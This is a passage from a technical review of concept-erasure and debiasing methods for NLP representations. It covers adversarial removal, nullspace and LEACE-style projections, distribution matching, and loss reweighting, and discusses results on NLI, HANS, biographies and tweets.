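In practice, independence is only approximate. Zhao and Gordon show that a gap between the groups' shares of positive predictions lowers the bound by the same amount. They trained a network on US census records to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, with an adversary for gender. In these data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn that much, a difference of 19.7 points. The last column below follows from their results.

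| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in positive predictions | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 | 16.9% |

Errors increase as the gap shrinks, but the error rates are far above the bound throughout, so the bound can't have caused the increase. Zhao and Gordon nevertheless take the increase as confirmation of their theory. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. This additional loss looks more like damage from an excessive weight than a necessary result of independence.

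### Correlated and balanced data

The bound depends on the difference in label rates, so it is a property of the dataset. On balanced data, both the difference and the bound are zero. A model that always reasons correctly makes no errors on such data, and its predictions are independent of the shortcut.

On the 80/20 data, the same model's predictions do correlate with the shortcut, because the correct answers correlate with it. An adversary trained on those data would therefore penalise the model for correct predictions. To avoid the penalty entirely, the model would have to make errors that cancel the correlation.

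Suppose a model can recognise every contradiction but must label half of each group as contradictions. If it makes as few mistakes as possible, it misses 37.5% of the contradictions that contain negation and wrongly labels 37.5% of the non-contradictions without negation as contradictions. Both groups then have an error rate of 30%, which meets the bound exactly. If the model makes these mistakes at the same rates on balanced data, it labels 31% of the hypotheses with negation and 69% of the others as contradictions, and its accuracy is 81%. Enforcing independence on correlated data has reversed the shortcut, so the model now treats negation as evidence against contradiction. Similarly, a model can do well on VQA-CP by favouring answers that were rare in training.

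Training the adversary on balanced data avoids this conflict, but requires enough examples that break the correlation. Another option is to give the adversary the correct task label along with the representation when it predicts the shortcut. Label information in the representation then doesn't help the adversary, so a model that encodes only the correct label is not penalised. This corresponds to a weaker fairness criterion called equalised odds, which requires the groups to have the same rates of positive predictions among examples with the same true label. A perfect classifier satisfies it even when the groups' label rates differ.

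*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) later measured the trade-off for such weaker criteria too. It estimates the best accuracy attainable at each level of fairness on the CelebA and FolkTable datasets. The criteria are full independence of the predictions, equalised odds, and a version of equalised odds that compares only the examples with a positive label. The estimates show how far a method falls short of what is attainable on the data, which can't be seen by comparing methods with each other.

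## Erasing a shortcut by projection instead of by training

Projection methods leave the trained encoder unchanged and remove the directions that reveal an attribute from its output vectors, so there is no need to train an adversary against a changing encoder. There is also a proof that linear classifiers cannot recover the attribute from the resulting vectors.

### Iterative nullspace projection

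Earlier projection methods for word vectors relied on a direction that people had chosen, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows for an attribute with two values:

1. It trains a linear classifier with weight vector *w* to predict the attribute from the fixed vectors.

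2. It replaces each vector *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) · *w*. This is the nearest vector to *h* in the nullspace of *w*, the set of vectors for which *w*·*h* = 0. The classifier now gives every example the same score.

3. It trains a new linear classifier on the projected vectors, which has to use a direction perpendicular to the first.

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

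Each round trains a new probe on vectors that stay fixed during its training. The encoder also can't restore a deleted direction with its sign reversed, as it can in adversarial training. But each round removes one dimension. Kumar and colleagues proved that probes also use features that merely correlate with the attribute, so a round can delete information the task needs.

Ravfogel and colleagues first removed gender from GloVe word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which is also non-linear, scored at chance, so even a non-linear probe's failure is weak evidence of removal. Removing ten learned directions lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken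 from word pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7%.

They also applied INLP to a sentiment classifier built on DeepMoji, using the tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. The first column below is the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, with the proportions reversed for sad tweets. The gap is the difference in true positive rate between the two dialect groups.

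| Share | Accuracy, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

Before projection, accuracy rises with the correlation, which suggests that the test tweets have the same proportions as the training tweets. If so, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits a classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect to 70% accuracy in the last row and 80% in the row above. The fall to 67% in the last row is therefore close to what independence would require, but the fall to 66% in the row above is much larger, probably because INLP also deleted information about sentiment.

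Ravfogel and colleagues did not compare INLP with adversarial training. In Han and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of tweets, projection made dialect much harder to recover with a linear probe than adversarial training did, but it lowered task accuracy, whereas adversarial training raised it.

### A linear adversary and a single projection

A 2022 method, linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), kept the adversarial game but restricted both players. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a contest between a linear predictor that tries to recover the attribute and a linear transformation of limited rank that tries to prevent this. In outline, the objective is

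max over P, min over *w* and *b*: E[loss(*w*·P*h* + *b*, *z*)]

where P is a projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions and *z* is the attribute. An encoder can respond to an adversary by storing *z* in a new form. P can only choose which directions to delete, so it can't hide the attribute in a product of two components that were independent of it before.

The method still needs gradient-based training. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed a simpler alternative in the same year, which computes the mean vector of each group and removes the direction between the two means. On word vectors, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better on a standard test of associations between names and stereotypes, though the paper attributes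 most such effects to rounds run after gender was already hidden from linear classifiers.

### Zero covariance and the LEACE projection

*LEACE* explains why one projection is enough. Let *z* be 0 or 1, let *p* be the share of examples with *z* = 1, and let δ be the mean vector of the examples with *z* = 1 minus the mean vector of the others. Then

Cov(*h*, *z*) = *p*(1 − *p*) · δ

so the covariance is zero exactly when the two groups have the same mean. The theorem states that this is also exactly when no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including cross-entropy.

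Suppose first that the means are equal. Any linear classifier then gives both groups the same average score. For a convex loss, replacing every score in a group with the group's average can't raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). Every example then has the same score, so the original classifier was no better than a constant guess.

For the other direction, take the best constant guess, which gives *z* = 1 the probability *p* for every example. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the classifier's weights is

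E[(*p* − *z*) · *h*] = −*p*(1 − *p*) · δ

If the means differ, this gradient isn't zero, and a small step along δ gives a classifier that beats the constant guess.

A projection therefore only has to send δ to zero. For an attribute with *k* values, this means removing at most *k* − 1 directions. The NLI label has three values, so after deleting two directions from InferSent's 2,048-dimensional hypothesis vectors, a linear probe could learn nothing about the label from the data used to fit the projection. When Stacey and colleagues instead trained the encoder against twenty linear adversaries, their best linear probe still scored 53%.

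Many projections send δ to zero. LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. With *m* for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of the vectors, assumed invertible, the formula for a two-valued attribute reduces to

r(*h*) = *h* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − *m*)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

For example, let *h* = (*h*₁, *h*₂) have mean zero, variances 2 and 1, and covariance 1. Suppose the groups differ only in the mean of *h*₁, so δ = (1, 0). Deleting *h*₁ gives (0, *h*₂), a mean squared change of 2. The formula gives (*h*₂, *h*₂), a mean squared change of 1, because it replaces *h*₁ with its best linear estimate from *h*₂, which has the same mean in both groups.

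*LEACE* tested erasure by projection on gender in short biographies, using vectors from the last layer of a frozen BERT. After LEACE, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. RLACE came close to this result, but INLP did not reach it with a small change to the vectors. LEACE was about a hundred times faster than RLACE. In an experiment on parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

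Fairness improved less reliably. A classifier that predicted people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3% accuracy on the edited vectors, and its average gap in true positive rate between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on those vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing most of the reduction even though a linear probe couldn't detect gender in them.

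### Equal means, unequal variances

A vector can meet LEACE's condition and still reveal the attribute completely. Suppose *h* is a single number, equally likely to be 1 or −1 when *z* = 0, and equally likely to be 3 or −3 when *z* = 1. Both groups have a mean of zero, so LEACE leaves *h* unchanged. Logistic regression on *h* learns a weight of zero and predicts 50% every time. A quadratic probe, which receives *h*², is always right, because *h*² is 1 when *z* = 0 and 9 when *z* = 1.

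The next layer of a network can recover the attribute in the same way. Suppose it has two ReLU units that output max(0, *h*) and max(0, −*h*). Their sum is 1 when *z* = 0 and 3 when *z* = 1, so a linear classifier after this layer predicts *z* perfectly. InferSent's task classifier also has a hidden layer, so it could in principle use a shortcut that linear probes can't detect after LEACE.

For this problem, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which edits every layer in turn and fits each projection to the output of the layers already edited. That makes the attribute linearly unpredictable at each layer, but information about it can still pass through. In the example, scrubbing the two ReLU units removes their sum and keeps their difference, which is *h* again, so another non-linear layer could recover *z*.

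Scrubbing can also damage a model badly if the attribute matters for its task. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

The guarantee has other limits besides the type of probe and the layer:

- **New data.** The group means are equal on the data used to compute them. On new text they are only approximately equal, and Ravfogel and colleagues warn that text from a different distribution may not be protected.

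- **Subsets.** Female nurses could score higher than male nurses along some direction while female surgeons score lower than male surgeons. The overall means could then be equal even though a linear probe trained only on nurses succeeds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore imposes its constraint separately within each task label. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce this problem by training each round's classifier on examples with one randomly chosen task label.

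- **Other measures.** The theorem concerns convex losses, not accuracy, so a simple threshold rule can still beat chance on groups with equal means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise notes that equal means don't make every linear score uninformative when researchers measure it by ROC-AUC.

### Matching whole distributions

Kernel methods extend linear erasure by applying it to features computed from the vector, such as squares and products. In the example, equalising the mean of *h*² would defeat the quadratic probe. But a different kernel computes different features, and *LEACE* reports that erasure fitted with one kernel doesn't transfer well to others. Similarly, Stacey and colleagues found that non-linear probes recovered a shortcut their linear adversaries missed.

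*Shielded Representations* (2023) instead extends INLP to neural probes. Each round trains a non-linear classifier and moves every vector towards the surface where that classifier is undecided. If *f*(*h*) is the classifier's score, with zero meaning undecided, the step is

*h* ← *h* − *f*(*h*) · ∇*f*(*h*) / ‖∇*f*(*h*)‖²

For a linear classifier without a constant term, this is the INLP projection. For a curved surface, one step is only an approximation.

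In July 2025, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, dropped the classifier from the training altogether. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions alike. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(*h*₀, *h*₀′)] + E[k(*h*₁, *h*₁′)] − 2 · E[k(*h*₀, *h*₁)]

where *h*₀ and *h*₀′ are independent draws from one group and *h*₁ and *h*₁′ from the other. The kernel k(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the groups ±1 and ±3, with σ² = 2, it is about 0.80, although their means are equal.

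Gradient descent reduces the discrepancy while a second loss keeps the matrix close to a projection of a chosen rank (the number of dimensions kept). A final step turns the result into an exact projection. A "cascaded" version first applies a form of LEACE, because matching distributions by gradient descent tends to leave some difference in the means.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the finished vectors with new multilayer neural probes, averaging over five runs. They compared LEOPARD with two earlier non-linear methods, FaRM and KRaM, which use neural networks to spread out the vectors within each group.

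| Method | Biographies: gender | Biographies: profession | Tweets: dialect | Tweets: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | – | – |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 15 dimensions | – | – | 57.2% | 70.2% |

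Chance accuracy is 53.5% for gender and 50% for dialect. On biographies, LEOPARD gives the best trade-off as measured by probe accuracy, but hiding gender from these probes still lowers the task score by at least 14.5 points. On tweets, it leaves more dialect information and loses more sentiment accuracy than either competitor. A linear projection can remove a non-linear trace only by deleting all the directions involved.

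Description length ranks the methods differently from probe accuracy. It is the number of bits needed to communicate the attribute with the probe's help, so a higher value means the attribute is harder to learn. FaRM scored 236.9 kilobits on gender and the 150-dimensional LEOPARD vectors scored 192.2, although the probe's final accuracy was higher on FaRM's vectors. Near-chance accuracy is therefore not enough to determine which method removed more gender information.

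If the discrepancy were exactly zero on the full population, no probe could recover the attribute. LEOPARD only reduces an estimate from a sample, and probes still beat chance, so it offers no such guarantee. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that gradient reversal and kernel methods fall short of full removal, but they tested neither. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting against every non-linear probe without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

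### Preserving covariance with the task label

LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible, without taking the task into account. A shortcut correlates with the label by definition, so removing its direction can also remove much of what a linear classifier uses for the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, June 2025) adds a second condition to LEACE. Its projection, SPLICE (SPLINCE in later papers), reduces the vectors' covariance with the attribute to zero and leaves their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the projections that do both, SPLICE is the one that changes the vectors least.

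In the two-component example, suppose the covariances of *h*₁ and *h*₂ with the task label are 0.6 and 0.2. The three projections then give:

| Projection | New vector | Mean squared change | Covariance with the task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting *h*₁ | (0, *h*₂) | 2 | (0, 0.2) |
| LEACE | (*h*₂, *h*₂) | 1 | (0.2, 0.2) |
| SPLICE | (3*h*₂, *h*₂) | 5 | (0.6, 0.2) |

All three new vectors depend only on *h*₂, so none contains more information about the task than the others. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after any two projections that delete the same directions, provided its loss has a unique minimum. SPLICE can help only when the classifier stays fixed or when regularisation penalises large weights.

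The experiments measured predictions in both situations and relied on the theorem for the erasure itself. In one, a fine-tuned BERT was trained to recognise professors' biographies, with 90% of the training examples linking being a professor with being male. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared size of the covariance with the profession label, while SPLICE kept all of it by design. As the correlation grew stronger, SPLICE's lead over LEACE widened on test data without the correlation, both overall and on the worst-performing group. With all 28 professions and a retrained classifier, where the correlation is weaker, the methods were statistically indistinguishable.

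They also edited the last layer of Llama language models without retraining the models. They wanted to stop stereotypes (a plumber is probably a man) from affecting the choice between "he" and "she" while keeping the influence of facts (a waitress is a woman). The numbers below are the factors by which the odds of "he" multiply when a profession's stereotype or fact score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

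| Projection | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype's influence, and SPLICE kept more of the factual signal. But SPLICE raised that signal well above its original level in one model and lowered it in the other, so a model's behaviour can change even when the covariance doesn't. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links pronouns to the right profession, accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to more layers. They acknowledge that SPLICE can distort the vectors, because it prioritises preserving the covariance over keeping the change small.

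### CURE and the return of a trained eraser

*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, September 2025) goes back to training a network to remove the shortcut, but leaves the language model frozen. It targets shortcuts based on a review's subject, such as treating any mention of food as a sign of a positive review. GPT-4o first labels each review with its main concept. A concept classifier learns to predict these labels from the language model's vectors, and its weights then stay fixed.

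A small network *f*, the content extractor, learns to change each vector *x* so that the fixed classifier gives every concept the same probability. A second network *g* tries to reconstruct *x* from the result. Apart from a temperature setting, the extractor's loss is

KL(concept prediction ‖ equal probabilities) + λ · ‖*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *x*‖²

Another module then maps the original vector and its extracted content close together, and the task classifier trains on that module's output. An adjustable margin controls how close the two must be. The module can also push them apart, which strengthens the shortcut for uses where it is reliable.

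The results are for reviews on which the concepts don't predict sentiment:

| Model | IMDB accuracy, before and after | Yelp accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.7% → 84.0% | 89.8% → 92.0% |
| MPNet | 79.3% → 81.5% | 89.0% → 90.8% |
| RoBERTa | 78.8% → 83.5% | 89.3% → 91.5% |

Without the reconstruction network, RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp was only 79.8%. Kocak and colleagues suggest that the extractor had begun to give all inputs similar vectors, the trivial solution that Edwards and Storkey described for adversarial training.

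The accuracy gains are evidence of better generalisation, but they don't show that the vectors no longer encode the concept. The training reviews cover the concepts most strongly linked to sentiment and the test reviews cover those least linked to it, so the test doesn't directly measure whether the model still associates food with praise. Kocak and colleagues also don't report testing the debiased vectors with a new probe. The extractor only has to fool one fixed classifier, which is easier than fooling an adversary that keeps learning.

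The two parts of the loss also conflict. If *g* could reconstruct the original vector perfectly, applying *g* and then the old concept classifier would recover the concept as accurately as before. Kocak and colleagues take the convergence of both losses as evidence that the concept and the content are separable. But the extractor could also satisfy both by storing the concept in a form that *g* can decode and the fixed classifier can't.

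## Whether a model that encodes a shortcut still uses it

Adversarial training and projection are meant to remove the shortcut from the representation, but a model can encode a shortcut without relying on it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied methods that improve BERT's answers on examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Most of these methods also made the shortcut easier to read from BERT's vectors.

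### Three losses that act on the predictions

Each method they tested trains the main model without an adversary, using a weak model that captures the shortcut. Some weak models receive only shortcut features, such as the hypothesis alone or measures of word overlap. Others are small networks, or networks trained on little data, in the hope that they will learn little besides the shortcut. Only the main model is used after training. Below, *p*_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the right label, and *p*_m is the main model's.

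Product of experts multiplies the weak and main models' probabilities for each label, rescales them to add up to one, and computes the cross-entropy loss on the result. With two labels, this multiplies the models' odds. If the weak model gives the right label odds of 9 to 1, the combined probability is 90% even when the main model is undecided. If the weak model gives it odds of 1 to 9, the main model needs odds of 81 to 1 to reach 90%. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

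Debiased focal loss changes how much each example counts:

−(1 − *p*_b)^γ · log *p*_m

With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the right label a probability of 90%, and 0.81 if that probability is 10%. Orgad and Belinkov used the same kind of weighting but replaced the weak model with a classifier for race or gender.

Confidence regularisation first trains an ordinary model, the teacher, on the task. It then lowers the confidence of the teacher's predictions on examples where the weak model does well, and trains a new model of the same kind to reproduce the adjusted predictions.

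None of the three losses penalises information in the representation. They affect it only through the predictions.

### Measuring how easily a probe learns

Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on NLI and on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. They then froze the models and trained linear probes on the vector for each sentence pair. Separate probes predicted whether all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and whether any of 27 negation words is present. Each probe's data had equal numbers of examples with and without the feature.

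They measured success mainly by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels using the probe's predictions. They used online coding, in which the probe trains on a first batch of labels and predicts the next batch, then trains on both and predicts a third, and so on. Each predicted label adds −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. A probe that needs many examples adds more bits in the early batches, so the total reflects how easily it learns as well as how accurate it becomes.

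Compression is the length without a probe divided by the length with one. For 10,000 two-way labels, the length without a probe is 10,000 bits. If the probe reduces it to 2,500 bits, compression is 4.

The published values seem too high by a constant factor. Useless vectors should give a compression of 1, but BERT with random weights scores about 1.4 on nearly every two-way task, including some where even trained models are barely better than chance. Measuring one length in bits and the other with natural logarithms would produce a factor of 1.44. A constant factor wouldn't affect comparisons between models.

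### Higher HANS scores and higher compression

The table shows some results for models trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The HANS columns cover only pairs where the overlap rule wrongly predicts entailment.

| Training | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – | 1.4 | – |
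| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Focal loss, weak model trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, models trained together | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Word overlap is much easier to extract from BERT after ordinary fine-tuning than before it, and every debiasing method tested on MNLI made it easier still. The strongest methods nearly doubled the HANS score for overlap and raised compression from 3.2 to 4.8 or 4.9. The baseline's HANS score is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points across the five runs.

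The pattern has exceptions. Among models trained on SNLI, ordinary fine-tuning gave a compression of 4.6 for overlap. Confidence regularisation lowered this to 4.2 and one version of focal loss to 4.1, and both improved HANS accuracy. Debiasing can therefore improve a model's answers without making the shortcut easier to extract. For negation words in MNLI, compression rose slightly even in some models that did no better on hard examples.

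Mendelson and Belinkov also report that the methods that most improve robustness tend to have the highest compression. The correlation was positive in six of seven comparisons, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. But each comparison covered only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level by the usual test. The difference between ordinary and debiased models is better evidence than the ranking among the debiased ones.

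Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the test separately for each NLI label and found the same trends, so the label can't explain the result. This check was needed because entailment is more common among pairs with high overlap, so the probes could have picked up the label instead of the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues had warned that probes exploit such correlations. The increase was also fairly specific to shortcuts. On nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, compression hardly differed between ordinary and debiased models.

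### Correcting for a shortcut requires detecting it

One explanation is that the model needs the feature to answer correctly. To see that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", it has to match the words of the two sentences and then compare the words' roles. In doing so, it also detects that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Mendelson and Belinkov similarly suggest that information about negation may help a model generalise.

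The losses may also teach the model to use the shortcut in reverse. Suppose that 80% of high-overlap training pairs are entailed, and that the weak model knows this and nothing else. Under focal loss, each entailed pair then counts 0.2^γ and each of the others counts 0.8^γ. The weighted odds of entailment for a high-overlap pair are

(0.8 · 0.2^γ) / (0.2 · 0.8^γ) = 4^(1 − γ)

With γ = 1, the odds are even, and overlap no longer predicts the label. With γ = 2, the share of entailment is 20%, and with γ = 4 it is 1.5%. Overlap is then a strong sign that the pair is not entailed, so detecting overlap helps the model during training. Mendelson and Belinkov raised γ from 1 to 4 and found that compression increased, as this calculation predicts, though they don't propose this explanation.

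Product of experts can have the same effect if the weak model is overconfident. If the weak model assigns entailment a probability of 95% where 80% would be right, the main model has to reduce the odds from 19:1 to 4:1. It must therefore favour the other labels whenever it detects high overlap.

A reversed shortcut would also raise the HANS scores in the table, because they cover only non-entailed pairs, and a model that never predicts "entailment" gets all of those right. Scores on the entailed half of HANS would show whether this happened, but the table does not include them. A reversed shortcut can raise scores on VQA-CP in the same way.

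For these reasons, a higher HANS score and higher compression together don't prove that a model has learned to ignore a shortcut it still encodes. They show that a model's answers can improve without removing the shortcut, and that a probe score is a poor measure of robustness. Removal still matters for privacy if other people can read the vectors, and for later training if someone puts a new classifier on top of them. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test adversarial training, so their results don't show what happens when the loss penalises the representation.

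### Erasing a feature and watching the predictions

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature, for example inside the network, and observing the model's behaviour. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and others introduced in 2021, researchers project the feature out of the vectors and measure how much the model's predictions change. They compare this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions, since any deletion might do some damage. The experiment that removed parts of speech from LLaMA made the same comparison, and only the targeted deletion harmed the model.

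Projecting out a feature to test whether a model uses it can fail in two ways. If the predictions don't change, the model may still be using a non-linear trace of the feature that the projection missed. If they do change, the projection may have removed something else that correlates with the feature. The second problem is hard to avoid for a shortcut, because a shortcut always correlates with the label.

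Researchers can instead change the input. The network then runs as usual on the kind of text it was trained on, but the edit may change more than the shortcut.

### Nine shortcuts in BERT and six in RoBERTa

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for shortcuts and the edits that test them. Their procedure works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for negation words in the hypothesis.

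2. A statistical test keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. This step, together with the removal of faulty and duplicate patterns, reduced 625 candidates to 10.

3. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without being told what it should be.

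4. The classifier reads both versions. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, in all three training runs of each. Here are five of them:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average drop | BERT | RoBERTa |
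|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | No | No |

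The two models differ even though they learned from the same data, which supports the distinction between what a dataset contains and what a model uses. The last row is weaker evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret it as a strong correlation in the data that the models did not exploit. But the average drop is larger than for the confirmed pattern above it, and the test had only 27 pairs, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. It is safer to conclude that the test couldn't settle this case.

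A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits, half of them from NLI. The original label was still correct in 45 of the 50 NLI edits, and the targeted pattern was gone in 98 of the 100. Edits often removed several patterns at once, so each drop may include the effects of other patterns and is an upper bound on the targeted pattern's own effect.

The overlap results have another possible explanation. GPT-4o has to paraphrase to remove shared words from an entailed pair without changing its label, and recognising a paraphrase is harder than recognising a repeated word, so even a model with no shortcut might become less sure of the entailment. Paraphrases that leave the amount of overlap unchanged would be a useful control.

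Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on sentiment classifiers, where the patterns were lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". None of the 13 patterns they could test on two datasets counted as exploited, and the average changes were below one point. The classifiers presumably found enough evidence of sentiment in the rest of the review.

By contrast, erasing the same features from the representation with LEACE, the projection that equalises the groups' means, lowered accuracy on film reviews from 92.1% to 72.2%. This is probably because the directions associated with "excellent" also carry most of the other evidence that a review is positive, rather than because the classifier depended heavily on those words, as an amnesic reading would suggest. The comparison used one model and one training run, but it shows that the two kinds of intervention can give very different results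 for the same features.

### Debiasing methods compared on HANS

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to debias the NLI models. They compared methods including product of experts, LEACE and several ways of giving more weight to neglected examples, but did not test an adversary. They report overall HANS accuracy and separate scores for the three kinds of non-entailed pair. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, so the last column can be calculated from the others.

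| Method | RoBERTa, all of HANS | BERT, all of HANS | BERT, not entailed (average) | BERT, entailed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.5% | 52.4% | 5.4% | 99% |
| Whole model fine-tuned on balanced groups | 76.7% | 56.8% | 16.3% | 97% |
| LEACE | 71.6% | 57.3% | 40.1% | 75% |
| Extra weight on earlier mistakes | 72.5% | 58.2% | 31.2% | 85% |
| Product of experts | 78.0% | 63.8% | 32.9% | 95% |
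| Product of experts with group weights | 78.6% | 65.0% | 36.5% | 93% |

The largest gain, 12.58 points for BERT, came from a product of experts that also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's accuracy rose by 31 points on non-entailed pairs and fell by 6 on entailed ones. It had therefore become somewhat less likely to answer "entailment" even when that was correct, but simply reversing the shortcut would have lowered accuracy on entailed pairs far more, so a reversal can't explain most of the improvement.

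LEACE comes much closer to that trade. It gained 35 points on non-entailed pairs but lost about 25 on entailed ones, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. LEACE lowered RoBERTa's overall HANS score. Erasure reduced the preference for entailment but also damaged the ability to do NLI.

Another method, deep feature reweighting, freezes the encoder and retrains only the last layer, using groups in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. With BERT on MNLI, this lowered accuracy by 3.4 points without improving robustness. It worked best of all the methods for detecting toxic online comments, where the shortcut is the mention of identity groups such as Muslims or gay people. BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and identity rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell by less than two points.

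Because the encoder was frozen, its vectors contained exactly as much information about these identities as before, and only the last layer's use of that information had changed. This separates encoding from use more cleanly than the HANS results of Mendelson and Belinkov, where both changed at once.

Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated the edit-based test on some of the debiased BERT models. Retraining the last layer reduced the average effect of removing the patterns by 62%, while product of experts reduced it by 52%, even though product of experts did much better on HANS. A smaller effect isn't always an improvement, because a classifier that is less confident overall will also change its probabilities less when the input changes. The lower MNLI accuracy after last-layer retraining is consistent with lower confidence, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

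### Interpolated learning

A method from July 2025 acts on the representation without an adversary. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a small network and treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority, where the shortcut probably fails. For each of the remaining examples, they pick a random minority example with the same label and mix the two vectors:

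*z* = (1 − λ) · *h*_majority + λ · *h*_minority

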